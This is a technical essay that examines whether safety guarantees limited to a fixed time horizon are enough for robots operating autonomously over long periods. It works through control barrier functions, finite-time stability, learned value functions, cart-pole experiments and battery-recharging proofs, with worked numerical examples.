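# Whether limited-duration safe policies suffice for long-duration robot autonomy

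## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Long-duration robot autonomy is the part of robotics that deals with robots working on their own for much longer than one battery charge lasts, on jobs such as environmental monitoring, search and rescue or precision agriculture. Such a robot must always avoid certain situations, such as a collision, a fall or a flat battery far from a charger. Its designers would like a mathematical guarantee that it will, but often they can get one only for a limited time. Ohnishi, Notomista and colleagues (2019) argued in *Constraint Learning for Control Tasks with Limited Duration Barrier Functions* that "in some applications" a robot can achieve long-duration autonomy given only the existence of limited-duration safe policies, which are control rules that keep it safe for a fixed time. They illustrated this on simulated robots that monitor an area and break off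 to recharge. They published the revised version in the journal *Automatica* in 2021.

The strength of the claim varies slightly between sources. In the abstract, Ohnishi and colleagues write that a finite guarantee is sufficient "in some applications", while in the body of the paper they write that it is "often" sufficient. The project page for *Constraint Learning for Control Tasks with Limited Duration Barrier Functions* adds that the time covered must be "sufficiently long". The claim depends heavily on these qualifiers, and assessing them requires a few definitions.

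### States, policies and safe sets

In an invented example, a small robot is on a straight track with a charger at one end. Its battery loses 0.1 percentage points of charge every second, whether or not the robot moves. The robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, and its owner wants the charge to stay at or above 20%.

The *state* of a robot is the list of numbers that, together with the commands it receives, determines what happens next. On the track, these numbers are the distance from the charger and the remaining charge. A *policy* is a rule that turns the current state into a command, here a speed. The *safe set*, written O, contains every state the robot is allowed to be in, here every state with at least 20% charge. The *horizon*, written T, is the length of time a guarantee covers.

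Under Ohnishi and colleagues' definition of limited-duration safety, a robot is safe up to time T if some policy keeps it inside O for that long whenever it starts in a smaller set within O. That smaller set is the *start set*, written C_T, and the policy is a *limited-duration safe policy*. The definition doesn't cover anything after T or restrict where the robot is at T.

A guarantee of safety for five minutes can hold even when the robot can no longer stay safe after that. If the robot is 400 metres from the charger with 50% charge, it is safe for the next 300 seconds whatever it does, because the battery takes that long to drain to 20%. But even if it turns round at once and drives to the charger at top speed, it will still be 100 metres away when the charge reaches 20%.

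An *invariant set* excludes such cases. If the robot starts in the set, some policy can keep it there forever. On the track, one invariant set contains every state whose charge is at least 20% plus 0.1 percentage points for each metre from the charger. From any of these states, the robot can drive straight to the charger and stay there. At 400 metres, the invariant set requires a 60% charge and the safe set only 20%, so the invariant set is much smaller than the safe set around it.

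### From an invariant set to a command

Even when a safe policy exists, the robot needs a way to choose its action at each moment. The standard tool for that is the *control barrier function*, a function of the state whose rate of change the controller restricts at every instant to keep a chosen set invariant. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The theorem applies to a set described by a smooth function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. If the slope of h is nonzero on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary point.

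Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary. A control barrier function extends it inwards: at every state, some available command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at zero h may not fall at all.

For the robot on the track, let h be the charge minus 20 minus 0.1 times the distance. Ames and colleagues use a constraint of this form for recharging robots, subtracting both a minimum reserve and the energy needed to reach a charger from the stored energy. Driving away from the charger at u metres per second changes h at a rate of −0.1 − 0.1u. If α(h) is 0.01h, the condition is u ≤ 0.1h − 1.

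The robot's task also supplies a desired command, say half a metre per second outwards. A *quadratic program*, a small optimisation problem with a squared quantity to minimise and linear constraints, picks the permitted speed closest to the desired one. When h is 30, the limit is 2 metres per second, so the robot follows the desired command unchanged. The limit starts to slow the robot when h falls below 15. At 10 the robot stands still, at 5 it retreats at half a metre per second, and at 0 it drives home at full speed. The constraint produces this retreat without a programmed "go and recharge" mode.

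This takes little enough computation to run on real machines. Ames and colleagues describe a two-wheeled Segway whose onboard computer solved its quadratic program in 0.4 milliseconds on average, and which stayed upright after a kick that toppled it when the barrier function was off. But the program covers only the present instant, so the controller accounts for the future only through h, and therefore through the invariant set that somebody worked out beforehand.

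### Why a guarantee for all time is hard to get

On a straight track, one can write down the invariant set by inspection, but for most robots someone has to find it. Ames and colleagues cite a result that, under mild conditions, if some policy keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, then the function describing that set is a control barrier function. Finding the function is therefore the same problem as finding the set, and theorems of this kind do not solve it. Ohnishi and colleagues call finding such a set difficult in general, unless one assumes that the system is stable.

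The Segway example gives some idea of the work involved. Limiting the tilt angle alone was not enough, because the motors accept only 15 volts in either direction and the speed and rate of tilt are also bounded. The engineers computed the set numerically on a grid with 75 values for each of three state variables, about 420,000 points, then fitted a polynomial to the result. A robot with six state variables would need roughly 178 billion points at the same resolution. One way to avoid the grid is to define h as the worst value that some evasive manoeuvre reaches over an infinite future. Unless a formula is available, however, the computer approximates that future by simulating a finite stretch of it.

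Limits on the commands make matters worse because they shrink the set. Suppose the track robot's top speed drops from 1 to 0.8 metres per second. The old h is now wrong. At h = 0 it requires a retreat at 1 metre per second, which the robot can't reach, so the quadratic program has no solution. The trip home now uses 0.125 percentage points of charge per metre, so at 400 metres the robot needs 70% charge instead of 60%. Correcting h takes one line of arithmetic for the track robot, but in general it is a research problem. In *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions*, Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2023) used machine learning to train an additional constraint whose only purpose is to keep the quadratic program solvable. Their hard cases are those in which a command affects the constrained quantity indirectly, as when an engine's force changes a car's speed, which then changes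 its position.

A safety guarantee for all time also depends on the robot's surroundings, because a proof of invariance applies to a model, and the model must stay accurate indefinitely. The charger must keep working, the ground must stay firm, and the trip home must keep taking the amount of energy originally calculated. Notomista (2020), in *Long-Duration Robot Autonomy*, treats failures of such assumptions as normal, since robots in the field for long periods will meet conditions that nobody planned for in the design, and even solar charging may fall short when the weather changes. A finite-horizon guarantee also rests on such assumptions, but they are easier to defend for ten minutes than for ten years.

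A finite horizon can be a deliberate choice rather than a concession. *Prescribed-Time Safety Design for Strict-Feedback Nonlinear Systems* (Abel, Steeves and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that enforces safety only for a period the user chooses, because a conventional barrier function would keep restraining the machine for longer than the user needs. In that setting, protection is no longer needed when the guarantee ends, but a robot left in a forest would still need it, so the claim of Ohnishi and colleagues needs an argument.

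### Survival before performance

The claim grew out of a research programme called robot ecology. In *Robot ecology* (2018), Egerstedt, Pauli and colleagues observe that an organism and its habitat are tightly coupled, and propose treating a robot the same way. They write the robot's survival conditions as barrier functions and join them with logical operators such as "and", so that the robot must, for example, keep its battery charged and avoid collisions.

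The usual alternative is to find the policy that scores best on some measure of performance. In *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2018) object that optimal policies are fragile because they are optimal for one precise model, which a long deployment will probably violate. Methods that combine energy and task performance into a single score also need careful tuning, or the robot may give up survival for a short-term gain. Their own formulation has robots "do nothing, subject to task and survivability constraints". The controller minimises effort under a survival constraint that it may not relax and a task constraint that it may relax for a penalty.

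A finite guarantee seems natural in this programme, since the aim is a policy good enough to keep the robot going, not the best one. But the battery problem does not require settling for a finite guarantee. In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) had already treated keeping the battery from ever running out as a set invariance problem, using ordinary control barrier functions. Ohnishi and colleagues borrowed this setting, and their recharging robots illustrate that a weaker tool, which they call a limited-duration barrier function, can also work.

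Notomista uses "long-duration" for time horizons much longer than the life of a battery, such as a week of work on a one-hour battery. In this literature, the term does not mean "for ever". The experiments are shorter than a week. In one, six robots monitored a rectangular area on the Robotarium, a shared robot testbed, while avoiding two moving obstacles, and each robot went through two charging cycles. This fits the definition of long-duration, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in the two-hundredth cycle. An argument for indefinite operation needs a proof that nothing is used up from one cycle to the next.

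Staying safe is also different from getting work done. Computer scientists have long distinguished *safety*, the property that nothing bad happens, from *liveness*, the property that something good eventually happens, and Ames and colleagues apply the distinction to control. A robot that never leaves its charger is safe but does no work. The two aims also compete in practice. *Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* (2022) notes that the energy constraints in its simulations pull robots away from their tasks. "Autonomy" presumably includes doing the task, so a policy that keeps a robot safe forever may still not be enough for autonomy.

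### Three readings of the claim

The sentence in the abstract speaks of the "existence" of limited-duration safe policies and leaves open for which T they have to exist. There are at least three ways to fill this in:

(a) For one fixed T, there is a start set C_T and a policy that keeps the robot in O for time T from every state in C_T.

(b) For every T, however long, there is such a start set and such a policy.

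(c) For some T, such a start set and policy exist, and the policy also returns the robot to C_T before T runs out.

Reading (a) is only the definition of limited-duration safety. It cannot be sufficient by itself, because almost any robot meets it if T is short enough. For example, a robot with limited speed standing a metre from a cliff is safe for some fraction of a second under any policy.

Reading (b) does not imply safety forever, because the start set may depend on T. Ohnishi and colleagues note that, for a given policy, the start set gets smaller as T grows. If the charger is removed from the track, a 600-second guarantee requires 80% charge at the start, an 800-second guarantee requires a full battery, and no state supports a longer one. If battery capacity were unlimited, then for every T some starting charge would last that long, so (b) would hold, but every robot on the track would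 still eventually run down. To get safety forever from (b), a further condition must keep the start sets from shrinking in this way.

Reading (c) requires only one horizon, and a modest one may be enough. It adds the *return condition*, which requires the robot to be back in the start set before its current guarantee expires. Suppose the charger is back and the robot leaves it with 80% charge, which gives 600 seconds. If the robot spends 400 of them on a trip out and back, it reaches the charger with 40% and must regain 40 percentage points in under 200 seconds. If it does, the same guarantee starts again, and the robot has also done some work. If the charger is too slow or a trip takes longer than planned, the guarantee expires before a new one can start.

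Read literally, the abstract's sentence is closest to (a), with any other conditions the claim needs covered only by the phrase "in some applications". The abstract's example includes a charger, which makes (c) possible.

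## How a guarantee for a limited time is made

All three readings of the claim start from a policy that keeps the robot safe for a time T. To obtain one, Ohnishi and colleagues relax one part of the control barrier function. This gives a *limited-duration barrier function*, a smooth, nonnegative function B of the state. B is small where the robot is far from danger and large where it is close to it, the opposite of h for the track robot.

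### A barrier that may rise

Two positive constants, L and β, determine both sets. The safe set O contains the states where B < L/β. The start set C_T contains the states where B ≤ (L/β)e^(−βT). Since e^(−βT) is less than 1, the start set lies inside the safe set. At every state in O, some available command must satisfy

dB/dt ≤ α((L/β)e^(−βT) − B) + βB,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

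The first term on the right is an ordinary control barrier condition. On its own it would keep the robot in the start set forever, because it is zero at the edge of that set and B could not rise there. The second term, βB, relaxes this condition by letting B keep rising at the edge, so the robot may leave the start set. Outside the start set the first term is zero or negative, so B cannot rise faster than βB.

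A quantity that increases at a rate of β times its own size grows exponentially, by a factor of e^(βT) in time T. B is e^(βT) times as large at the edge of the safe set as at the edge of the start set, so the robot needs at least time T to get from the start set's edge to the safe set's edge, whichever route it takes.

For the track robot with its charger removed, let B be the number of percentage points of charge used since the battery was full. The 20% charge limit corresponds to B = 80. With β = 0.005 and T = 200 seconds, the start set is B ≤ 29.4, or a charge of at least 70.6%. B rises by 0.1 per second. The permitted rise is 0.147 per second at the edge of the start set and more beyond it, so the robot meets the condition there. Inside the set, the term α(q) = 0.005q raises the permitted rate enough for the robot to meet the condition too. A robot starting at 70.6% charge is therefore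 guaranteed to stay safe for 200 seconds, though it would actually last 506. The guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for exponential growth, while B grows linearly here.

The controller enforces the condition through the same kind of quadratic program as before. The limited-duration version needs no more computation than the ordinary one, and the extra βB term permits more commands, but the guarantee lasts only for T.

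### When the clock starts

Ohnishi and colleagues prove in their first theorem that a robot that starts in C_T and always obeys the condition is safe up to time T, provided its commands don't change too abruptly from one state to the next. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot leaves the safe set, and let T_e be the time of its first exit. It must have crossed the edge of C_T before then. Let T_p be the time of the last such crossing, when B equals (L/β)e^(−βT).

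From T_p until T_e, the robot is outside the start set, so B rises no faster than βB. Let s be a quantity that equals B at T_p and rises at exactly βs, reaching L/β at time T_p + T. The comparison lemma, a standard result, implies that B stays at or below s throughout, so B cannot reach L/β before T_p + T. Since B equals L/β at the edge of the safe set, the robot cannot leave the set before then, and T_e is at least T_p + T.

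A comparison with a single-variable system can also characterise ordinary barrier functions. In *Characterizing Safety*, Konda, Ames and Coogan use one to derive conditions for invariance, which lets them drop some of the usual smoothness assumptions.

The theorem guarantees safety for a time T from the start, but the proof shows that the robot stays safe for at least T after its last departure from the start set, at time T_p. A robot that spends an hour inside the start set and then leaves is therefore safe for at least T more. If it returns before T runs out, the count restarts at its next departure. However, the condition doesn't require it to return. Outside the start set, B may rise to L/β, and a robot that satisfies the condition can reach the edge of the safe set at T_p + T with no safe command left.

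### An ancestor from the missile age

Control engineers had worked on guarantees for a limited time since the 1950s. In *Short-time stability* (1961), Peter Dorato objected to the classical definition of stability, under which a system is stable if bounded inputs always produce bounded outputs. He argued that an engineer usually needs to know the actual bound and often cares about only a finite interval. His example was a missile, whose variables must stay within critical values for the limited time it flies. Weiss and Infante developed the theory further in *Finite time stability under perturbing forces and on product spaces* (1967), also seeking a more practical concept than the classical one.

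*Robust finite-time stability design via linear matrix inequalities* (Dorato, Abdallah and Famularo, 1997) defines finite-time stability using three numbers, c1, c2 and T. A system is finite-time stable if its squared state size stays at or below c2 until T whenever it starts at or below c1. An unstable system can meet this definition if it diverges slowly enough, and a system that eventually settles can fail it if its squared state size exceeds c2 before T. In the proof, the squared size may grow exponentially at a rate of at most γ, where γ is chosen so that c1·e^(γT) = c2. Setting c1 = (L/β)e^(−βT), c2 = L/β and γ = β gives the growth limit in the proof for the limited-duration barrier function.

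The paper's numerical example is a system whose dynamics can vary between two extremes, and no single feedback rule of the kind considered stabilises both. The best rule found gives a γ of about 1.06. With c1 = 1 and c2 = 2, this is low enough for T = 1/4, which allows a γ of up to 2.77, but not for T = 1, which allows only up to 0.69. Starting closer in, with c1 at about 0.69, gives a guarantee for T = 1. For T = 10, c1 would have to be about 0.00005.

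The old name can mislead because "finite-time stable" can also describe a system that reaches its resting point in a finite time. *Finite-Time Stability Analysis* (Xu, 2020) distinguishes the two concepts.

Ohnishi and colleagues replace the squared size of the state with any suitable function B. They also replace the single feedback rule with a limit on the command at each moment, so the robot can do other work within that limit.

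### Getting B from a policy

Someone still has to find B, and here the finite version has a real advantage. Ohnishi and colleagues build it from any policy φ, including one that eventually fails. First they assign a cost ℓ to each state, below L inside the safe set and at least L outside. They then define a *value function* V, which for a robot starting at a state x inside the safe set is

V(x) = ∫₀^(T_e) e^(−βt) ℓ dt + (L/β)e^(−βT_e),

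where T_e is the time at which the robot first leaves the safe set under φ. The integral adds up the running cost, with later costs counting for less. The last term is a penalty of L/β for leaving, which also counts for less the later it falls.

When the cost inside the safe set is zero, only the penalty remains, so V is below (L/β)e^(−βT) exactly when T_e is more than T. The start set then consists of the states from which φ keeps the robot safe for at least T. On the track without a charger, the start set for 200 seconds becomes every state with at least 40% charge, which removes the pessimism of the hand-made B.

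When the cost is not zero, V still satisfies the Bellman equation, the basic identity of reinforcement learning. In continuous time, for a robot that follows φ, the equation is dV/dt = βV − ℓ. V rises at rate β because the penalty is getting closer, and falls by the cost the robot has just incurred. Since ℓ is never negative, V rises no faster than βV, which is the growth limit B must satisfy.

Inside the safe set, φ therefore always meets the condition, so the quadratic program always has a solution there. The track robot's h lacked this property once the robot's top speed dropped. A robot can use any command within the limit and need not follow φ, which serves only as proof that such a command exists. The program's solution must also vary smoothly enough with the state, which requires the limit to leave a little slack.

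This construction requires the discount rate β. Without it, the total cost over an infinite future is finite only if φ brings the robot to rest at a state with zero cost, a condition Ohnishi and colleagues consider too restrictive. Discounting also helps in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that computes how close to danger the robot will come starting from each state. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), the infinite-horizon value function in that method can be discontinuous, and a discount factor is one way to address this.

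A robot can learn V from experience, as is routine in reinforcement learning. But to learn what happens near the edge of the safe set, it sometimes has to leave the set. The method therefore assumes a simulator, a reasonable model, or a robot that can leave the safe set during training without breaking.

### Making room for error

A learned value function, V̂, only approximates V. It may rise faster than the limit allows or assign an unsafe state a value in the range for safe states. The second theorem of Ohnishi and colleagues addresses both errors.

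For the first problem, they calculate ℓ̂ = βV̂ − dV̂/dt, with the robot following φ. This is the cost for which V̂ would be exactly right. Where ℓ̂ is negative, V̂ rises faster than its limit, βV̂. They choose a constant c large enough that ℓ̂ + c is never negative in the safe set, and add c/β to V̂ everywhere. This doesn't change how fast the function rises, but it raises the limit by c, so the new function stays within the limit throughout the safe set.

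For the second problem, they set the new edge of the safe set to the lowest value that the corrected function takes outside O. Every state below the new edge is then in O. The new start set is again the part of the safe set with values up to e^(−βT) times the new edge. If this start set is not empty, the guarantee still holds, but for a smaller safe set and a smaller start set.

Both corrections require knowledge about every state, but training visits only some of them. Finding c requires the lowest value of ℓ̂ over the whole safe set, and calculating ℓ̂ requires a model of the dynamics and the slope of V̂. Finding the new edge requires the minimum of V̂ over all the unsafe states under consideration. In their remarks on the theorem, Ohnishi and colleagues advise choosing a sufficiently large c and a sufficiently low edge "in practice". This is sensible engineering, but unless someone checks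 the chosen values, the guarantee rests on the assumption that they are sufficient.

### Why a longer guarantee covers fewer states

The threshold for the start set, (L/β)e^(−βT), falls exponentially as T grows. Some of this decrease is unavoidable, since fewer states allow φ to hold for ten seconds than for one. The rest depends on the choice of cost function.

The cart-pole problem, which Ohnishi and colleagues use for their tests, shows how large that part can be. The controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it from falling. The cost is 1 when the pole leans more than about 78 degrees from upright and 0.1 otherwise, and β is about 0.1 per second, so the edge of the safe set is at 10. For an exact value function, these settings give the following start sets.

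| Guarantee T | B at the edge of the start set | Time the balancing policy must last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9.0 | 1.1 s |
| 5 s | 6.1 | 5.7 s |
| 10 s | 3.7 | 12.1 s |
| 20 s | 1.4 | 32.4 s |

The start set is empty beyond 23 seconds, even if the policy could balance the pole forever, because a running cost of 0.1 alone adds up to a value of 1. A lower running cost or a larger L would raise this limit, and Ohnishi and colleagues recommend both.

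The learned function supports a much weaker guarantee than the exact one would. In the paper's plot for a cart at rest, the colour scale starts at 4.8, near the centre, where the pole is upright. A policy that balanced the pole forever would give a value of about 1 there. Because the edge of the safe set is at 10, a lowest value of 4.8 supports a guarantee of at most about 7 seconds for a cart at rest, although the balancing policy kept the pole up for the full 10 seconds on average in its own trials. The correction for approximation error reduces the guarantee further. At T = 5, every 0.1 added to c lowers the threshold for V̂ by about 0.4, and a c of about 0.32 would leave none of the plotted states in the start set.

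A guarantee for all time is even harder to learn this way. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a robot a reward of 1 for each safe step, discounted by a factor γ per step, and ends the run at the first unsafe one. A state from which the robot can stay safe forever has an optimal value of 1/(1 − γ), and one from which it is bound to fail within H steps has a value of at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). Any threshold between these two values separates the states and yields an ordinary control barrier function. A learned value function also works if its error is less than half the gap. With γ = 0.99, safe states have a value of 100, and the tolerable error is about 18 if every unavoidable failure happens within 100 steps, but only about 0.002 if some take 1,000 steps. The learner has to distinguish states that lead to failure after a long time from those that allow the robot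 to stay safe forever, even though discounting gives them almost the same value. A limited-duration barrier function doesn't require this distinction, though it also needs a smaller error as T grows.

### The cart-pole tests

Ohnishi and colleagues first trained a balancing policy, then learned a limited-duration barrier function from it, with T set to 5 seconds. They tested the function by using it to constrain policies that made no attempt to balance the pole. Each trial lasted at most 10 seconds.

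| Policy under the constraint | α(q), for q above zero | Average time before the pole fell |
|---|---|---|
| Random pushes | 0.1q | 10 s |
| Random pushes | 3.0q | 5.58 s |
| Constant push | 0.1q | 4.73 s |

With random pushes and the tighter α, the average reached the maximum. This is encouraging, but random pushes to left and right partly cancel out, and the paper reports no result for the same pushes without the constraint. The looser α makes a difference only inside the start set, since α was set to zero outside it. At B = 4.8, it lets B rise by about 4.3 per second, compared with 0.6 for the tighter α, so the robot can leave the start set much sooner. It should still last 5 seconds after that. The average of 5.58 is consistent with this, though some runs could have been shorter.

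The constant push is the most demanding test because it always presses against the limit in the same direction. Ohnishi and colleagues judge the average result of 4.73 seconds "sufficiently close" to 5. It is close enough to check that the constraint takes effect at about the right time. But the theorem guarantees at least 5 seconds, and an average below that means at least one run fell short. Since the theorem's proof is sound, at least one of its assumptions must have failed in that run.

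There are several possible explanations. The paper reports neither c nor the corrected edge of the safe set for this test, and it does not state whether every trial began in the start set. The theorem requires a smooth function, but the paper's network uses ReLU units, which produce a function with kinks. The function was learned in steps of 0.01 seconds and then converted to continuous time. The model that turned it into limits on the push leaves out friction, and the paper describes that model as "(locally) accurate". The learned function also ignores the cart's position. A constant push may carry the cart to the end of its rail, where the model no longer applies.

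The numbers alone are not enough to identify the cause, but they allow a rough estimate of the size of the error. Suppose B's rate of increase exceeds the limit by a constant d. If a run begins at the edge of the start set, a d of about 0.04 per second, or 4 to 7% of the permitted rate, is enough to shorten it from 5 seconds to 4.73. If the run begins at B = 4.8, it should spend about two more seconds inside the start set, and d would have to be at least 0.36 per second.

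Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, study how ordinary barrier functions perform when the real dynamics differ from the model. An ordinary condition can correct such errors if the controller also enforces it just outside the set, because the further h falls below zero, the harder the condition pushes it back. The limited-duration condition in these tests has no such correction outside the start set. An excess in B there raises the limit on B's further growth, so a small error shortens the safe time more if it happens early than if it happens later.

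The learned function did help train a new policy to move the cart to the left without dropping the pole. All ten trials succeeded after seven episodes with the constraint, while none succeeded within fifteen without it. Ohnishi and colleagues had chosen settings under which the constrained version would learn within fifteen episodes, and they report finding no settings under which the unconstrained version would do so.

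That result requires only a function that steers the learner away from bad states, but a robot that has to reach a place within 5 seconds needs a guarantee that holds for the full 5 seconds. Its designer can allow for the error by asking for a longer guarantee than the job requires. If d is 0.04, a nominal T of 5.3 seconds is enough. If d is 0.36, T has to be about 7.7 seconds, which is more than the learned function can support for any of the plotted states.

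## How recharging turns one guarantee into many

The limited-duration condition restricts how fast B may rise but doesn't specify a destination. Yet in the battery example of Ohnishi and colleagues, robots that satisfy the condition stop working and drive to their chargers. They do this because B includes the energy a robot needs to get there and the horizon T is longer than the battery can last.

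### A battery inside the barrier

The robot's state consists of its stored energy E and its position p. The function ρ(p) gives the energy the robot needs to reach its charger from p, and is zero only at the charger. On the straight track, ρ was 0.1 percentage points per metre. The energy has to stay above a minimum, Emin, and can't exceed a maximum, Emax. The robot never loses energy faster than Kd.

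Ohnishi and colleagues then choose

B = Emax − E + ρ(p),

which is the energy already used plus the energy needed to get home. They put the edge of the safe set at B = Emax − Emin, so the robot is in the safe set when E > Emin + ρ(p). This leaves out states in which the battery is above its minimum but the robot can no longer get home, such as the track robot at 400 metres with 50% charge. Close to full charge they modify B so that a completely full battery also falls outside the safe set. They call this detail "not practically relevant"; it satisfies a technical requirement of the definition.

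The controller always assumes the worst-case drain. B then rises at a rate of Kd + dρ/dt, and the limited-duration condition becomes

dρ/dt ≤ βB − Kd + α((Emax − Emin)e^(−βT) − B).

Outside the start set, the last term is zero or negative. With the paper's numbers, βB is less than a quarter of Kd everywhere in the safe set, so the right-hand side is negative outside the start set. A robot that has left the start set must therefore reduce ρ by heading home.

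### Why the robot arrives in time

The robot must reach its charger before its battery runs too low. Ohnishi and colleagues show when this is guaranteed in their Proposition 2. Suppose a robot begins in the start set with energy E0, and T is longer than (E0 − Emin)/Kd, the time its energy would take to fall to Emin at the worst-case drain. Suppose it also obeys the condition throughout the safe set, except at the charger or when almost fully charged. Then it reaches the charger by the time its energy falls to Emin.

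The proof compares how long B takes to grow with how long the battery takes to drain. After the robot last leaves the start set, B needs at least T to reach Emax − Emin, but at the worst-case drain the energy would fall to Emin sooner. When E equals Emin, B equals Emax − Emin + ρ, which is at or beyond the edge of the safe set. The robot can't have an empty battery while inside the safe set, so it must have stopped obeying the condition earlier. It may do that with a partly used battery only at the charger.

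This still holds if the battery drains more slowly than Kd. The robot then has more energy at each moment, which makes B smaller and the limit on ρ stricter.

The condition requires the robot to stay safe for longer than its battery allows. The robot can do this only by reaching the charger, so the condition doesn't need an explicit charging requirement. The proposition also holds trivially for a robot whose energy never falls to Emin, and such a robot need not visit the charger at all.

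### One trip home in numbers

For their simulation, Ohnishi and colleagues set Emax to 1, Emin to 0.55, Kd to 0.01, β to 0.005 and T to 50. At the worst-case drain, a full battery reaches the minimum after 45 time units, so T is long enough for any initial charge.

The edge of the safe set is at B = 0.45, and the edge of the start set is at B = 0.45e^(−0.25), or about 0.35. A robot is in the safe set when E − ρ is more than 0.55, and in the start set when E − ρ is at least about 0.65. A robot in the start set therefore has a reserve of at least about 0.10 on top of the energy it needs for the trip home.

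Suppose a robot leaves the start set with E = 0.92 and ρ = 0.27, its battery drains at the worst-case rate, and it returns as slowly as the condition allows when α is zero outside the start set.

| Time since leaving the start set | E | ρ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 33 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.41 |

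The robot reaches the charger after about 33 time units. Its energy would have reached the minimum at 37, and the guarantee would have expired at 50. On arrival E − ρ is 0.59, so the robot is still outside the start set. It must charge until E − ρ exceeds 0.65 before the same guarantee can begin again.

If the horizon were 30 time units, shorter than the 37 that the battery lasts, the start set would be larger, and the same robot could leave it with ρ at 0.31. After 30 time units of the slowest permitted return, it would be at the edge of the safe set, with E at 0.62 and ρ at 0.07. It could still reach the charger by reducing ρ at 0.01 per time unit. However, the condition allows a rate as low as 0.00775 there, and at that rate the battery would reach its minimum with the robot still 0.016 short of the charger, even though the guarantee for 30 time units had held.

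### Six robots covering an area

The simulation has six robots, each with its own charger. Their task is *coverage control*, in which robots spread out over an area so that every point has one fairly near it and more important points have one nearer. Each robot's cell is the set of points closer to it than to any other robot, and the robot moves towards the cell's weighted centre. Ohnishi and colleagues gave the area two centres of importance, one half as strong as the other. They allowed the controller to relax the coverage task but not the battery constraint, which each robot can enforce using only its own battery level.

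All six robots began inside their start sets, worked, and went to their chargers when the constraint required it, and their battery levels never fell below 0.55. The plot of these levels is the paper's main evidence for the claim about long-duration autonomy.

The test is fairly gentle. The paper reports one random seed and no comparison with an ordinary barrier function. Each robot has its own charger, so none has to queue. The simulated battery also drains at 0.01E, which is 8% to 45% slower than Kd as E falls from 0.92 to 0.55. With that battery, the robot in the table would re-enter the start set after about 23 time units, while still on its way home, and would reach the charger with at least 0.65. This follows from the gap between the drain the controller assumes and the actual drain, and the proposition does not guarantee it. Ohnishi and colleagues also state in a footnote that they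 assume, without checking, that their B meets all the conditions of the definition.

### From one arrival to the next

Proposition 2 covers only the robot's first arrival at the charger. Whether the robot can work for a long time depends on what happens after that.

Under the battery assumption as printed, a robot cannot gain energy at the charger, which would make the charger useless. But the proof applies the assumption to the time the robot spends away from the charger, to conclude that its energy hasn't risen since it started. The printed version is therefore probably a mistake for one that forbids gaining energy anywhere else. With either version, the proposition's mathematics does not include recharging.

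In the simulation, a separate rule keeps a robot that comes within 0.05 of its charger there until its battery reaches 0.92. The paper's abstract describes the charging behaviour as emerging naturally from the constraints, which is accurate for the drive to the charger but not for the programmed stay. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a robot as it left, because its charge drops below 0.92 before it has gone 0.05. The code therefore presumably records that the robot has finished charging.

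A robot at the charger with E = 0.92 has E − ρ = 0.92, well inside the start set. At the worst-case drain, its battery lasts at most 37 time units, which is less than T. Proposition 2 therefore applies to the next stretch of work as it did to the last, and by induction to every later one. Suppose the robot then drives straight out at a speed that raises ρ by 0.01 per time unit. It reaches the edge of the start set after 13.5 time units with E at about 0.78. If it returns as slowly as allowed, it reaches the charger about 17 time units later with E at 0.62, and the next charge restores E to 0.92.

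The argument assumes two things that the proposition doesn't establish, that the charger works on every visit and that it returns the robot to a state at least as good as the one from which the first guarantee started. The robot's safety while charging also depends on the charger, because the limited-duration condition does not apply there. The second assumption is a special case of the return condition, and it could fail gradually, for instance as an ageing battery holds less energy.

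### The same battery with an ordinary barrier function

Ohnishi and colleagues took the battery setting from an earlier method that needs no finite horizon. In 2018, Notomista, Ruf and Egerstedt, in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks using Control Barrier Functions*, used an ordinary control barrier function of the same form as the track robot's:

h = E − Emin − ρ(p).

"Persistification" is their word for turning a task that would run down the battery into one that the robot can continue indefinitely. The set where h is at least zero is the limited-duration version's safe set together with its boundary. The controller makes this set invariant while the robot is away from its charger. If the battery is draining at rate Kd when h reaches zero, ρ must fall at the same rate.

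For a robot that can move directly in any direction, Notomista and colleagues give an explicit formula:

ρ = (Kd/k) log(d/d₀).

Here d is the distance to the centre of the charging station, and d₀ is the distance at which charging begins. The formula assumes that the robot approaches at a speed of k times its remaining distance. Dividing the logarithm by k gives the time the trip takes, and multiplying by Kd gives the energy. The proof that h is a valid barrier function assumes that the robot has no speed limit. The required speed at the edge of the set is kd, so on a small arena a designer can keep it below a real robot's limit by choosing a small k. However, a smaller k makes ρ larger, so the robot turns back earlier.

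Recharging is a separate mode in this method as well. A robot starts charging only if it is at its station and its energy is below a lower threshold, so one that passes through on its way to work doesn't stop. It resumes its task once its energy exceeds an upper threshold. The invariant version depends on a working charger just as much as the limited-duration version does, because a robot may arrive with exactly Emin, and if the charger doesn't work, the set is no longer invariant.

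Notomista and colleagues tested the method on six real robots, which covered an arena of 130 by 90 centimetres on the Robotarium for an hour. Each robot recharged for ten minutes at least once. The researchers set Kd from the fastest discharge they had measured over several charging cycles. The actual discharge was only roughly linear, but all the robots began charging before their voltage fell below the minimum. Coverage was worse whenever some robots were charging, because the others couldn't fill the gaps completely. The test was short, but it included real batteries and charging, unlike the six-robot simulation of the limited-duration version.

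### When the energy comes from the sun

A fixed charger makes ρ easy to define. Notomista and Egerstedt extended persistification to robots that can charge wherever there is enough light. They model the battery, with E now between 0 and 1, as

dE/dt = k(w − E), where w = 1/(1 + ((1 − E)/E)e^(−λ(I − Ic))).

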